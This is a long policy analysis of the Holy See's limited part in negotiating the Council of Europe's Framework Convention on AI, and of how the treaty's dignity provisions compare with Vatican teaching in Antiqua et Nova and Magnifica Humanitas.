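# The Holy See and the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence

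## The Holy See, the Council of Europe and the Rome Call before 2022

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Framework Convention) is the first binding international treaty on AI. It is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which are also named in its full title. The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 member states, based in Strasbourg and separate from the European Union. Its decision-making body is the Committee of Ministers, made up of the member states' foreign ministers or their deputies. The Committee adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024. The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, was one of eleven non-member states that took part in the negotiations.

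The Holy See does not appear among the convention's signatories in a copy of the treaty register from 23 October 2026. Its part in the negotiations is harder to establish. The Council of Europe says the member states negotiated the text "with the participation of all observer states", which include the Holy See, but that wording doesn't show whether its delegation rewrote whole articles or only listened. The Holy See was at least paying attention. On the day of the adoption, Archbishop Paul Gallagher, in effect its foreign minister, addressed the Committee of Ministers. The Catholic news agency SIR reported that he brought up the new convention and cited Pope Francis on the need to encourage good practices as well as prevent harmful ones.

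### The treaty and how a state joins it

The Framework Convention aims to keep activities across the whole life of an AI system consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, while leaving room for innovation. It does not regulate particular technologies. The Council of Europe presents it as a supplement to existing human-rights standards that fills gaps rapid technical change may open. As a framework convention, it commits its parties to general principles and results, and each party chooses the laws or administrative measures to achieve them. A Conference of the Parties, made up of official representatives of the states that have joined, monitors how far they are carrying out the convention's provisions. The Conference is not a court, and individuals cannot bring complaints to it.

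A state usually joins such a treaty in two steps: it signs to show that it intends to join, and later ratifies to become bound. Between the two, the general law of treaties requires the state not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but the state does not yet have to meet the specific obligations in the text.

The gap between signing a convention and ratifying it can be long. The Holy See signed the European Convention on Cinematographic Co-Production in 1993, and a Council of Europe factsheet from September 2010 still listed it as signed but not ratified. By then the Holy See had ratified six other conventions, on culture, university qualifications, archaeological heritage and cross-border television. None of the six is a human-rights treaty in the way the Framework Convention is.

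### Why the Holy See can sign treaties

The Holy See is distinct from Vatican City State, the small territory under the Pope's sovereignty, which dates from the 1929 Lateran Treaty with Italy. The Holy See's standing in international law is much older and does not depend on the territory. It governed no land between 1870, when Italy took Rome, and 1929, yet it went on exchanging envoys and concluding agreements with states. IRIS (2022), a French institute for international relations, counts it among the parties to the conventions on diplomatic relations and notes that it has relations with the great majority of states. IRIS also argues, against a common view, that the Holy See pursues its own interests as any state does.

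*Le Saint-Siège et les Organisations internationales* (2020), the Holy See's list of the intergovernmental meetings it followed that year, shows how the Holy See and Vatican City State divide their work. The Holy See took part in meetings on radio frequencies, satellites and postal services through the Governorate of Vatican City State (the territory's administration) and its communications department. The Council of Europe's AI meetings are listed separately, under the Holy See's own diplomatic mission in Strasbourg.

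The Holy See's right to sign Council of Europe treaties seems to come from its capacity to conclude treaties as a subject of international law, and from each treaty's own clause on who may join. The Council of Europe's 2010 factsheet instead attributed the right to observer status, under a 1993 resolution, but the resolution contains no such right. The Holy See had also ratified the European Cultural Convention in 1962, eight years before it became an observer. The Framework Convention is open to non-member states that took part in drafting it, so the Holy See qualifies.

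### What an observer state may do

The Holy See became the Council of Europe's first observer state on 7 March 1970. The United States, Canada and Japan followed in 1996 and Mexico in 1999, according to the Council of Europe's *Holy See // Observer State* page. By its fiftieth anniversary as an observer, the Holy See was following more than 30 committees and working groups, according to SIR's *Council of Europe*, and AI was one of many subjects it dealt with there.

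The Council of Europe's *Statutory Resolution No. (93)26 on observer status* (1993) sets out the terms. An observer state may appoint a permanent observer and send observers to the expert committees that are open to all member states. It may also send observers to conferences of specialised ministers if the host country invites it. It has no right to a seat on the Committee of Ministers or in the Parliamentary Assembly (the organisation's body of national parliamentarians) unless the body concerned decides otherwise. Since 2006 observer states have also been able to attend the regular meetings of the ministers' deputies.

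The detailed rules matter more for work inside a committee. The Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2011)24 on intergovernmental committees and subordinate bodies* (2011) applied to the preparatory work on AI from 2019 to 2021. *Resolution CM/Res(2021)3 on intergovernmental committees and subordinate bodies* (2021) replaced it on 1 January 2022, in time for the treaty negotiations, and kept the relevant provisions. Under both, observer states take part in meetings and receive the papers, but they pay their own costs and have no vote. They can make proposals, but these can go to a vote only if a committee member sponsors them.

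An observer state's lack of a vote probably matters less than it seems to. Under the same rules, committees other than the permanent steering committees do not normally vote on substance. They seek a unanimous recommendation, and if that fails they adopt a majority one and note the dissents. A well-argued intervention can therefore change a text, whoever makes it. However, an observer state cannot hold up a text by withholding its agreement, because unanimity requires only the agreement of the members.

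The rules also close committee meetings to the public, so there is little evidence of what an observer state did in them. Outsiders have to rely on the meeting reports, which the secretariat drafts, and on anything the state chooses to publish.

### The preparatory committee, 2019 to 2021

On 11 September 2019 the Committee of Ministers gave a mandate to the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence, or CAHAI. Its task was to examine whether a legal framework for AI, based on the Council of Europe's standards, was feasible and what it might contain. The Council of Europe's *Composition of the CAHAI* (2021) has 129 representatives on the committee. The 47 member states of the time were the members proper. Alongside them sat six observer states, 24 of the organisation's own bodies, nine international organisations, 26 internet companies and industry associations, and 17 human-rights, civil-society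 and academic groups. The six observer states were Canada, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico and the United States. (Israel is not formally an observer state of the Council of Europe, although its parliament sends observers to the Assembly, so other lists have five.)

The Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2019) for the first plenary, in November 2019, names one delegate from the Holy See, Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar and professor of moral theology and the ethics of technology. The Holy See's own list for the second and third plenaries, in July and December 2020, also names only Benanti, and its 2021 list includes him at the fourth and fifth, in February and July. Most of the larger member states sent officials from justice or foreign ministries, often several at a time. The choice of an ethicist suggests that the Holy See saw its contribution as moral argument more than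 legal drafting, though no document gives its reasons.

Benanti's delegation spoke at least once. According to the Council of Europe's *Rapport abrégé de la réunion* (2019), the summary report of the first plenary, the committee noted "with interest" information from three observer states, the United States, Mexico and the Holy See. That sentence does not mention Canada or Japan, which also had delegates there. The agenda item concerned the observers' own work on AI, so this was more likely a briefing than a proposal for the future treaty. The report does not include the content of the information. The committee then asked its secretariat to invite further contributions from participants by 16 December 2019. No written contribution from the Holy See to CAHAI has been found, either in answer to that invitation or later.

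The Holy See followed AI elsewhere in the Council of Europe. In March 2021 its diplomats in Strasbourg attended an information meeting on the subject. In June Paolo Ruffini and Michael Lukas represented it at a conference of media ministers in Nicosia on AI and democracy, and in October Archbishop Michael Blume attended a justice ministers' conference in Budapest on AI and the courts. The entries for these meetings show that the Holy See was interested in AI, but they don't show its positions.

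CAHAI's main product was a feasibility study, which the committee adopted at an online plenary of more than 200 people held from 15 to 17 December 2020. The Council of Europe's *The feasibility study on AI legal framework adopted by the CAHAI* says the adoption followed in-depth discussions with all participating members and observers. According to *The Council of Europe Publishes Feasibility Study on Developing a Legal Instrument*, on the legal blog Inside Privacy, the study's main conclusion was that existing regulation did not create enough legal certainty or trust, and that a new framework should combine binding and non-binding instruments.

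CAHAI's feasibility study recommended a legal framework for AI that "could include" a binding instrument, according to MediaLaws' *Council of Europe’s artificial intelligence expert committee CAHAI adopts feasibility study*. Digital Watch's *Council of Europe’s CAHAI adopts feasibility study on AI legal framework* set out options ranging from updating existing treaties, for instance with a protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights, to writing a new one.

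The caution followed a disagreement in the group preparing the study. Minutes published by the Council of Europe show that some members objected to any mention of a binding response in the opening chapter because they wanted to keep all options open. Others replied that a bare list of options would give CAHAI no guidance. That passage does not attribute these views to particular countries, so it does not show the Holy See's position.

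CAHAI finished its work in December 2021 with a paper on the possible elements of a legal framework. Its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), started in 2022 with instructions to run an international negotiation, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*.

### The Rome Call

The Vatican launched its own AI initiative between CAHAI's first and second plenaries. On 28 February 2020, the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body best known for its work on bioethics, presented the Rome Call for AI Ethics. *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (2022), the Rome Call's repost of that day's press release, names five first signatories. Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia signed as president of the Academy, Brad Smith for Microsoft, John Kelly III for IBM, Qu Dongyu for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, and Paola Pisano for the Italian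 government.

The signatories endorsed six principles:

1. **Transparency.** AI systems must in principle be explainable.
2. **Inclusion.** AI must take account of the needs of all human beings, so that everyone can benefit and develop.
3. **Responsibility.** Those who design and deploy AI must act responsibly and transparently.
4. **Impartiality.** They must keep bias out of what they create and do, for the sake of fairness and human dignity.
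5. **Reliability.** AI must do its job dependably.
6. **Security and privacy.** AI must be secure and must not intrude on its users' privacy.

The principles are mostly hard to disagree with and contain no thresholds or tests. An engineer would struggle to name a product that the reliability principle forbids. Human dignity appears only once, under impartiality. The press release uses "must" in several of the principles, but the sponsors only "express their desire to work together". The Call has no legal force. Paglia said that signing implied a commitment with real costs for companies, but the Call has no procedure for checking whether a company has met that commitment.

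The Rome Call succeeded in gathering support. In April 2021 Pope Francis set up the RenAIssance Foundation, which promotes the Call. The foundation's *Mission Report* (2023) records that eight universities signed at a summit at Notre Dame in October 2022, and that Paglia, Chief Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz and Sheikh Al Mahfoudh Bin Bayyah signed together at the Vatican on 10 January 2023, which gave the Call the backing of leaders from the three Abrahamic religions. Representatives of eleven world religions took part in an event at Hiroshima on 9 and 10 July 2024, which added sixteen signatories. The chip company Qualcomm joined in June 2025.

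The Rome Call and the Council of Europe's work had participants in common. Benanti, the Holy See's delegate to CAHAI, is the foundation's scientific director and, in its words, "one of the main proponents" of the Call. Microsoft and IBM were both on CAHAI's list of companies. It is therefore plausible that the Call's ideas came up in Strasbourg, but there is no record of it. Similarities between the Call's principles and CAHAI's papers would be weak evidence of influence, because transparency, fairness and security were already standard items in AI ethics by 2020. The OECD had adopted similar principles in 2019.

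Both the Call and the Framework Convention have signatories, but signing the Call creates no legal obligations, while ratifying the Convention does. Any organisation or individual can sign the Call through its website. Microsoft's signature gives no one a legal claim against the company, which could abandon the principles without breaking any law. A state that ratifies the Convention is obliged to the other parties to carry it out. It must bring its laws and administration into line with the treaty and report to the Conference of the Parties, and it remains bound until it formally withdraws.

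Companies cannot join the treaty, and its obligations reach them only through the laws of states that have ratified it. The Call had an advantage in this one respect, because it presented its principles directly to Microsoft and IBM four years before the treaty existed. But the Call was not legally binding on anyone, including the Holy See, and Paglia's signature for the Academy was a moral endorsement. The Holy See would have to join the Framework Convention in its own name to take on legal obligations under it.

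## The Holy See in the treaty negotiations, 2022 to 2024

The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) negotiated the Framework Convention over ten plenary meetings between April 2022 and March 2024. The official lists show a Holy See delegate at the first, third, fourth and fifth plenaries, so it is formally correct to count the Holy See among the negotiators. They show no Holy See delegate at the last five, including the March 2024 meeting at which the negotiators agreed the text.

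### Attendance at the ten plenaries

The CAI's secretariat drew up a list of participants for each plenary, with a separate part for observer states. The table gives the Holy See's entry in each list and, for comparison, the number of people listed for three other observers.

| Plenary | Date | Holy See | Japan | Mexico | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4–6 April 2022 | Paolo Benanti, professor of moral theology, Pontifical Gregorian University | 1 | 2 | 2 |
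| 2 | 21–23 September 2022 | No representative | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| 3 | 11–13 January 2023 | Paolo Benanti, same post | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | 1–3 February 2023 | Lucilla Viola, trainee, Holy See mission in Strasbourg | 7 | 3 | 11 |
| 5 | 2023 | Paolo Benanti, same post | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| 6 | 2023 | No representative | 6 | 3 | 13 |
| 7 | 2023 | No representative | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 8 | 2023 | No representative | 10 | 2 | 7 |
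| 9 | Early 2024 | No representative | 16 | 1 | 8 |
| 10 | 11–14 March 2024 | No representative | 16 | 2 | 7 |

This report orders the fifth to eighth plenaries by their lists' document numbers, which give only the year. The two 2024 lists have the same number, so their order is inferred, but the Holy See's entry is the same in both.

Benanti, who had already represented the Holy See in the preparatory committee, CAHAI, was its only delegate at three of the four plenaries it attended. The first of these took place in Rome, where he teaches. The Council of Europe's lists of participants for that meeting, the January 2023 meeting and the fifth plenary (Council of Europe, 2023) give his university post but no diplomatic or legal office.

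The Council of Europe's list for the fourth plenary names only one delegate from the Holy See, Lucilla Viola, a trainee at its mission in Strasbourg. Other states also brought trainees, but usually with senior colleagues. Israel's delegation, for instance, had an intern and six other people. Viola was probably there to follow the discussion and report back, since a mission is unlikely to ask a trainee to negotiate treaty language alone.

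Canada, at the other extreme, sent five people to the first plenary and fourteen to each of the two in 2024, among them government lawyers and officials from the foreign ministry and the Treasury Board Secretariat. Japan started with one official from its communications ministry and ended with sixteen people. Its delegation to the ninth plenary included officials from the foreign and economy ministries and the National Police Agency (Council of Europe, 2024). Delegations like these could check a proposed article against their own criminal law, privacy law and security policy during the talks, which a single theologian could not do.

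Mexico is a fairer comparison because its delegations were small and came mainly from its Strasbourg mission. It never had more than four people on a list and twice had only one, but it had someone at every plenary. One diplomat, Eva Pizano Cejka, is on nine of the ten lists. The Holy See also has a mission in Strasbourg, so it could have maintained a minimal presence. Cost does not convincingly explain its first absence either, since the Council of Europe's list describes the September 2022 plenary as a hybrid meeting that people could join remotely.

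The contrast grew as more states joined. Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay were among the observers by the seventh plenary (Council of Europe, 2023), and Argentina and Australia had joined by early 2024, bringing the number of non-member states to eleven. The Council of Europe (2023) recorded no representative for either Costa Rica or the Holy See at the eighth plenary. At both plenaries in 2024, the Holy See was the only one of the eleven without a delegate. Even Peru had a diplomat from its Geneva mission listed for the final meeting.

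IBM and Microsoft, two of the Rome Call's first signatories, attended the negotiations more often than the Holy See. IBM is on all ten participant lists and Microsoft is on five.

None of this shows that the Holy See opposed the treaty. Some member states also missed meetings. Cyprus and Iceland had no representative at any of the first four plenaries, and Iceland still signed the convention the day it opened for signature. An absence may mean that a small administration had other priorities.

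The Holy See has given no public reason for its absences. Benanti joined the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI in October 2023 and became chair of an Italian government commission on AI and the news media in January 2024. This work may help explain why he was not at the last few meetings, but not why the Strasbourg mission did not send someone in his place, as it had in February 2023.

The lists of participants show who took part, but not who spoke or for how long, and they do not distinguish a delegate who attended one session from one who stayed for three days. They also cover only the plenaries. The Holy See could have sent written comments or followed the work through informal contacts, and the lists would not record either.

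### How the negotiators drafted the text

The secretariat and the CAI's chair, the Swiss diplomat Thomas Schneider, prepared a first complete text in the summer of 2022, working from CAHAI's final paper. This text, known as the zero draft, was a basis for discussion, and no state had agreed to any of it. The committee discussed it at the second plenary in September 2022, the first plenary that the Holy See missed.

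The negotiators then worked through the text in three readings. In a reading, delegations go through a draft article by article, propose changes and try to settle their differences. The chair and secretariat put the results into a new draft, which becomes the basis for the next reading:

1. The first reading started from a revised zero draft dated 6 January 2023 and led to a consolidated working draft in July 2023.
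2. The second reading led to a new draft in December 2023.
3. The third reading took place in early 2024 and ended with the agreed text in March.

Benanti attended the January 2023 plenary, which opened five days after the date of the revised zero draft, so he could comment on it early. The Holy See had nobody at either plenary during the third reading, and probably nobody at those during the second. A state can do a lot in a first reading, when the text is still loose and other delegations can easily accept a good suggestion. But it can't defend that suggestion in later readings if it is absent, and those are when delegations trade one provision for another. The most disputed question, how far the treaty should apply to private companies, stayed open until the last meeting.

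Much of the detailed work took place in a drafting group, which the CAI limited to the European Union and states that might become parties to the treaty. The United States reportedly asked for this arrangement because it did not want to show its negotiating positions to outsiders. Civil-society organisations objected. Many attended the plenaries, which remained open to them, but they could not watch governments negotiate the wording in the drafting group. The Holy See could take part in the group as a potential party, but no public attendance record shows whether it did.

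The Council of Europe restricted most of the working papers to participants, which limits what outsiders can find out about any delegation, including the large ones. It published the main drafts, but these do not attribute wording to particular states, even where they set out alternative options because the negotiators disagreed. The committee's lists of decisions record what it decided but not the discussion. Outsiders learned about the American position on private companies mainly through leaks to journalists, who had little reason to look for leaks about the Holy See.

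### The search for a Holy See proposal

No amendment or written submission by the Holy See on the text of the Framework Convention has been published, and no other proposal from it is publicly known. This is weaker evidence that it made no proposals than it would be in an open negotiation, because here even an active delegation could have left no public record. The attendance record is more informative because it shows differences between delegations, and it suggests that the Holy See played a small part.

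The final treaty protects human dignity, a central idea in Catholic teaching, but the Council of Europe had its own reasons to use the term, so the article on dignity does not show that the Holy See influenced the text. The Council's 1997 convention on biomedicine has human dignity in its full title, and CAHAI's feasibility study treated dignity as a basic value for AI law. The secretariat staff at the plenaries also included the head of a "Directorate of Human Dignity, Equality and Governance" (Council of Europe, 2023).

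The Council of Europe may eventually declassify the working papers, and an amendment attributed to the Holy See would settle the question for the article concerned. An account by Benanti or another negotiator would also help, but less, because participants tend to remember their own interventions as important.

### Pope Francis's call for a binding treaty

Pope Francis publicly asked for a treaty on AI while the CAI was finishing its work. He did so in his annual message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, which he devoted to artificial intelligence and peace. The Vatican released the message in mid-December 2023, between the second and third readings in Strasbourg.

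In the message, Francis argued that states have a responsibility to regulate AI at home, but that its global scale also gives international organisations a decisive role. He went well beyond the voluntary Rome Call by urging the community of nations to adopt "a binding international treaty" on the development and use of AI in its many forms. He added that regulation should encourage best practices as well as prevent harmful ones.

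Despite the timing, little in the message suggests that Francis was endorsing the Council of Europe's treaty. He did not mention the Council of Europe, and he addressed all nations, while the CAI consisted of the 46 member states, the European Union and eleven other states. He also wrote at length about autonomous weapons, but the Framework Convention does not cover national defence. His words would fit a United Nations treaty at least as well.

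Governments were negotiating a binding international treaty on AI when the Pope made his call, and the Holy See had a right to take part, but it had no delegate at the two plenaries that followed his message. The Vatican may have wanted something more universal and seen the Strasbourg text as a regional project. Or the people who drafted the message may not have coordinated closely with those responsible for Council of Europe meetings. No public document shows whether either explanation is correct.

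### The adoption and Archbishop Gallagher's statement

The CAI could only recommend a text, so after the March 2024 plenary the draft went to the Parliamentary Assembly for an opinion and then to the Committee of Ministers. The Committee adopted it on 17 May 2024 at its annual ministerial session in Strasbourg. The Holy See had no vote, so it did not approve the treaty or have to decide whether to oppose it.

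At the session, Archbishop Gallagher told the ministers that the Holy See had followed the convention "with particular attention". This is the clearest official description of its role, and it suggests the modest one of an observer. A government that had pressed for particular articles would normally take some credit on the day of adoption. The lists also fit an observer better than a negotiator, though "particular attention" seems overstated because the Holy See missed six of the ten plenaries.

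SIR reported that Gallagher quoted a passage from Francis on good practices. The passage comes from the World Day of Peace message, where it directly follows the sentence calling for a binding treaty. The quotation as reported omits that sentence, although it was the most relevant to a meeting that was adopting such a treaty.

The omission may mean very little. Gallagher had a short speaking slot and other subjects to cover, and he may have thought it redundant to repeat a call for a treaty to ministers who had one in front of them. Or he may have wanted to avoid suggesting that this was the treaty Francis had asked for. Gallagher did not assess the text in his statement, as a whole or article by article, and he did not promise that the Holy See would sign it.

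## Human dignity in the treaty and in Vatican teaching

The Framework Convention and Vatican teaching on AI both treat human dignity as a basic standard. The treaty makes it one of several legal principles that governments carry out through their own laws, while Vatican teaching treats it as the reason for all the other rules and applies it to anyone who builds or uses AI. The practical difference is largest for weapons, which the treaty does not cover.

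### The treaty's provisions on dignity

Article 7, a single sentence, requires each party to "adopt or maintain measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy" in activities across the life of an AI system. The treaty defines neither term. Its preamble, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), expresses concern that some uses of AI may undermine dignity and autonomy. The preamble refers to existing human-rights instruments, starting with the Universal Declaration of 1948 and the European Convention of 1950, but doesn't explain why people have dignity.

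The Council of Europe's explanatory report, which does not bind the parties, describes dignity as the inherent worth of each person, whatever their background or circumstances, and autonomy as part of that dignity. It warns against AI that dehumanises people or reduces them to data points, and against presenting AI systems as human in ways that interfere with dignity.

Article 7 requires fairly little of a party. The word "maintain" means that existing law may be enough, so Germany, whose constitution opens with human dignity, might have little to add. Article 1 allows "legislative, administrative or other measures" and requires parties to scale them to the severity and likelihood of harm. Article 6 lets each party fit the principles to its own legal system. A party must also set up or designate an independent body to oversee compliance, and report to the Conference of the Parties within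 two years of joining.

Dignity is less important in the treaty's other articles. Article 14, on remedies, covers only violations of human rights. Article 16 requires parties to take the principle of dignity into account when they manage risks, but they have to consider banning a use of AI only if they think it is incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Someone who felt degraded by an AI system, but could not show that it had breached a recognised right, might therefore have no remedy under the treaty.

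### What the treaty covers

The treaty excludes national defence completely. The exclusion follows the Council of Europe's 1949 founding statute, which excludes defence from the organisation's work in almost the same words, and was not a decision about AI in particular. So even an active Holy See delegation would have had little chance of getting autonomous weapons into the text.

A party may choose whether to apply the treaty to AI activities that protect its national security interests. An intelligence agency's watch list, for example, could be exempt. The exemption rests on the presumption that such activities comply with international law, including human-rights law, and respect democratic institutions. The treaty creates no body that could overrule a government's view of what its security requires.

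The convention also excludes research and development on AI systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The rules for companies depend on whom they work for. The treaty applies in full to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private activity, each party chooses between two options and declares its choice when it signs or ratifies:

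1. It can apply the treaty's main principles and obligations, including Article 7, to private actors.
2. It can take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks from private AI.

A party that chooses the second option must still address the risks in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, and it may not use the choice to reduce its existing human-rights obligations. But it has wide discretion over the means and can change its declaration at any time. The European Commission has proposed that the EU take the first option and carry it out through its AI Act.

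### The Vatican's account in Antiqua et Nova

Two Vatican departments, one for doctrine and one for culture and education, issued *Antiqua et Nova* on 28 January 2025 with Pope Francis's approval. Its 117 numbered paragraphs are mainly for parents, teachers, pastors and bishops, though the departments hoped for a wider audience.

The argument begins with the meaning of "intelligence". According to paragraphs 10 to 12, AI researchers define intelligence by what a system can do, as in the Turing test, where a machine counts as intelligent if people cannot tell its behaviour from a human's. Human intelligence, by contrast, belongs to the whole person. According to paragraphs 16 and 17, a person is a unity of body and soul, and the mind does not normally know anything without the body. People also think and learn through relationships, and their capacity for relationships comes ultimately from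 God, according to paragraphs 18 to 20.

According to paragraph 34 of the note, people who see human intelligence and AI as much the same thing may start to value one another for the work they can perform. The Vatican holds that a person's worth depends instead on an inherent dignity that comes from creation in God's image, and that an unborn child, an unconscious person and a suffering older person have this dignity in full. The note refers to *Dignitas Infinita*, a Vatican declaration of April 2024, which calls this ontological dignity and distinguishes it from the kinds of dignity that people can lose through their conduct or circumstances.

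This argument does not depend on AI remaining weak. If dignity never came from ability, a machine that outperformed everyone would not diminish human dignity. Progress could make some of the note's other claims outdated, such as the statement in paragraph 32 that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment". However, the argument rests on a religious view of the person. Readers who don't share that view may feel that the note rules out machine thought by definition, since one of its footnotes states that even an AI that seemed truly intelligent would "remain functional in nature".

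Responsibility follows from the same view of the person. According to paragraph 39, only humans are moral agents, so a machine cannot take the blame for a decision. Ultimate responsibility should stay with human decision-makers, and someone should be accountable at each stage (paragraph 44). Users must also answer for the power they delegate, and regulation should keep all legal entities accountable (paragraph 46).

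*Antiqua et Nova* (paragraphs 66 to 70) accepts that AI can raise productivity and create jobs, but warns that it can also deskill workers, subject them to automated surveillance and make them keep pace with machines. The Vatican wants AI to assist human judgment without replacing it, and says technological progress should not aim to replace human work.

The body of *Antiqua et Nova* does not mention the Framework Convention, although the treaty had by then been open for signature for almost five months. It also does not repeat Francis's call for a binding treaty, although it quotes from the message in which he made that call. The closest reference is a footnote recalling that in March 2023 Francis welcomed "the efforts of international organizations to regulate these technologies". The Council of Europe was negotiating the convention at the time, but the footnote does not name any organisation.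 The omission is weak evidence of indifference, since a doctrinal note does not need to discuss treaties.

### What Magnifica Humanitas adds

Pope Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical on safeguarding the human person in the time of AI, on 15 May 2026. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), the official notice of its release ten days later, points out that this was the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*. That encyclical defended workers' rights in response to the industrial revolution and became the founding text of modern Catholic social teaching. The date suggests that Leo XIV sees AI as a change of similar importance to the industrial revolution. He had already linked the two in May 2025, when he explained his choice of name.

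The new encyclical also has more authority than *Antiqua et Nova*, because it is the Pope's own teaching, while the earlier note came from two Vatican departments. *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading*, a commentary on the website Ecumenism.net, identifies this authority and the encyclical's broader scope as the main advances on the note, and says that AI is no longer an appendix to Catholic social doctrine. The greater authority matters for Catholics, and probably for the Holy See's diplomats, who now have a papal text to cite, but it does not change any state's obligations under the Framework Convention.

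### How the two accounts differ

The first difference between the treaty and Vatican teaching is over where dignity comes from. The treaty relies on human-rights law, which affirms that everyone has dignity but deliberately leaves the reason open. Jacques Maritain, a Catholic philosopher who was then France's ambassador to the Holy See, reported in the late 1940s that people with opposed beliefs could agree on a list of human rights as long as nobody asked them why. The Vatican grounds dignity in creation by God, but it also describes human rights as a point of convergence with people who reject that reason. The two accounts are therefore compatible in most cases, but they are harder to reconcile on who has dignity. *Antiqua et Nova* includes the unborn, while the treaty does not address the question and many of the states that negotiated it permit abortion.

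The treaty and Vatican teaching also differ over who has duties. The treaty places duties on states and the European Union, whereas paragraph 43 of *Antiqua et Nova* directly addresses developers, owners, operators, regulators and users. Paragraph 110 adds families, civil society and international organisations, each acting at its proper level under the Catholic principle of subsidiarity, which holds that larger bodies should leave to smaller ones what they can do well. The Vatican's demands apply to far more people, but no court or regulator enforces them.

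The Vatican's standard applies without exemption to "every application of the technology at every level of its use", including use by armies, intelligence services and private companies. It can be this broad partly because the Vatican did not need dozens of governments to accept the wording.

### An autonomous weapon

The Framework Convention does not cover matters of national defence, so it would not apply to an army drone that selects and kills people without a human decision. Neither Article 7 nor the rules on risk assessment would bind the army, though other law would, in particular the law of armed conflict. If a police force bought the same drone for ordinary law enforcement, the treaty would apply in full, because the police are a public authority. The government would then have to assess the risks to human rights and consider whether to ban the use.

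The Vatican would object to the drone in either case. In paragraph 100 it quotes Francis's call for a prohibition on using lethal autonomous weapons, and his principle that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being". One reason it gives is that machines lack the human capacity for moral judgment. This objection would hold even if the drone made fewer mistakes than a soldier. The other reason, in paragraph 99, is that such weapons make war easier to wage and could start an arms race. Evidence could count against this prediction. The Vatican does not reject all military AI. Paragraph 103 asks for "the highest levels of ethical scrutiny" for AI in armaments, which would make little sense if every use were forbidden.

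### A private employer's hiring system

Suppose a company uses AI to rank job applicants and rejects the lowest-scoring half before anyone reads their applications. The treaty's effect depends on the country's declaration. If the country applies the main obligations to private actors, it must have measures on transparency, accountability and discrimination. Where the system could significantly affect human rights, rejected applicants should be able to complain to a competent authority and get enough information to contest the decision. The treaty attaches conditions to these duties, and applicants would rely on the national law that implements them. If the country has chosen "other appropriate measures", applicants may get much less protection. A public authority using the same system would come under the full obligations in either country.

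The principles in *Antiqua et Nova* apply fairly clearly to hiring software, though the document does not discuss it. Paragraph 94 urges caution about delegating social and economic decisions to algorithms that process data on people's makeup and past behaviour, and insists that people can change. Together with the passages on responsibility, this suggests that a manager should make the decision and answer for it. The Vatican does not suggest that employers must ignore skill, since being turned down for a job does not take away a person's dignity. But it leaves open how much a manager has to do, and one who spent ten seconds approving each of the software's rankings would technically be the human decision-maker.

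The treaty is more useful to the applicant in this case, at least where the country has chosen full coverage, because a moral duty on the employer gives the applicant nobody to complain to.

### A chatbot that poses as a friend

A company might sell a chatbot that tells lonely users it is a real person who cares about them. Article 15 of the treaty requires parties to "seek to ensure", as appropriate for the context, that people know when they are dealing with an AI system rather than a human. Because the company is private, this again depends on the country's declaration. Article 18 also requires parties to take account of children's particular vulnerabilities. The explanatory report's warning about presenting AI as human would support strict rules here but does not require them.

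*Antiqua et Nova* also says that misrepresenting AI as a person should always be avoided, and that doing so for fraudulent purposes is a grave ethical violation (paragraph 62). If a company offering an AI friend clearly told users it was a machine and they stayed anyway, the treaty would probably require little more for adults. The Vatican would still count the friendship as a loss if it replaced relationships with people, because AI can only simulate empathy and people need real relationships to develop (paragraphs 58 to 63). Paragraph 60 warns that children might learn to treat other people as they treat a chatbot. The Vatican does approve of AI that helps people connect with one another.

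This case separates dignity from autonomy, which Article 7 lists together. An informed adult who prefers a chatbot's company is exercising autonomy, and a government has good reason not to interfere. The Vatican can tell that adult the choice is bad without asking for a law against it.

### Criticism of the treaty's scope

In April 2024, before the treaty was adopted, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly unanimously approved an opinion on the draft. The opinion welcomed the draft but called its separate approach to the private sector "a significant loophole", since private companies develop and deploy many AI systems. The Assembly urged all member states to apply the treaty fully to companies. It also wanted security and defence activities to be exempt only if they complied with international human-rights law, and it proposed a provision on health and the environment. The final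 text contains a similar condition for national security but none for defence. It has no separate article on health or the environment, although the preamble mentions both and, under Article 19, parties should consider environmental implications in public consultations on AI.

The Conference of INGOs, which represents international non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, complained that the negotiators had diluted the text. The wording offers some support for this. Parties must take measures on reliability only "as appropriate", and the treaty merely calls on them to enable supervised testing of new systems. They must assess whether some uses need a ban but don't have to ban any.

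Defenders of the compromise reply that it brought in states from outside Europe. The United States, home to many of the largest AI companies, had resisted binding rules for the private sector during the negotiations, and it signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature. A stricter text might have attracted mainly EU countries, whose companies the AI Act already covers. This defence is reasonable but depends on the non-European states ratifying the treaty.

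PACE hoped that reporting and peer pressure would strengthen the treaty over time. There is some basis for this in the text, because every party must report on what it does about private companies, whichever option it has chosen. The critics' views are closer to the Vatican's than the treaty's provisions are, since paragraph 53 of *Antiqua et Nova* warns about the power that a few companies hold over the main applications of AI.

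### Is dignity too vague for law?

Some critics doubt that a principle of dignity can guide law. The American bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in 2003 that dignity was a useless concept in medical ethics because it meant no more than respect for persons or for their autonomy. People on both sides of some disputes, such as the one over assisted dying, also invoke dignity. Article 7 seems open to this objection because it defines neither dignity nor autonomy, and a company could not tell from reading it whether its product was acceptable.

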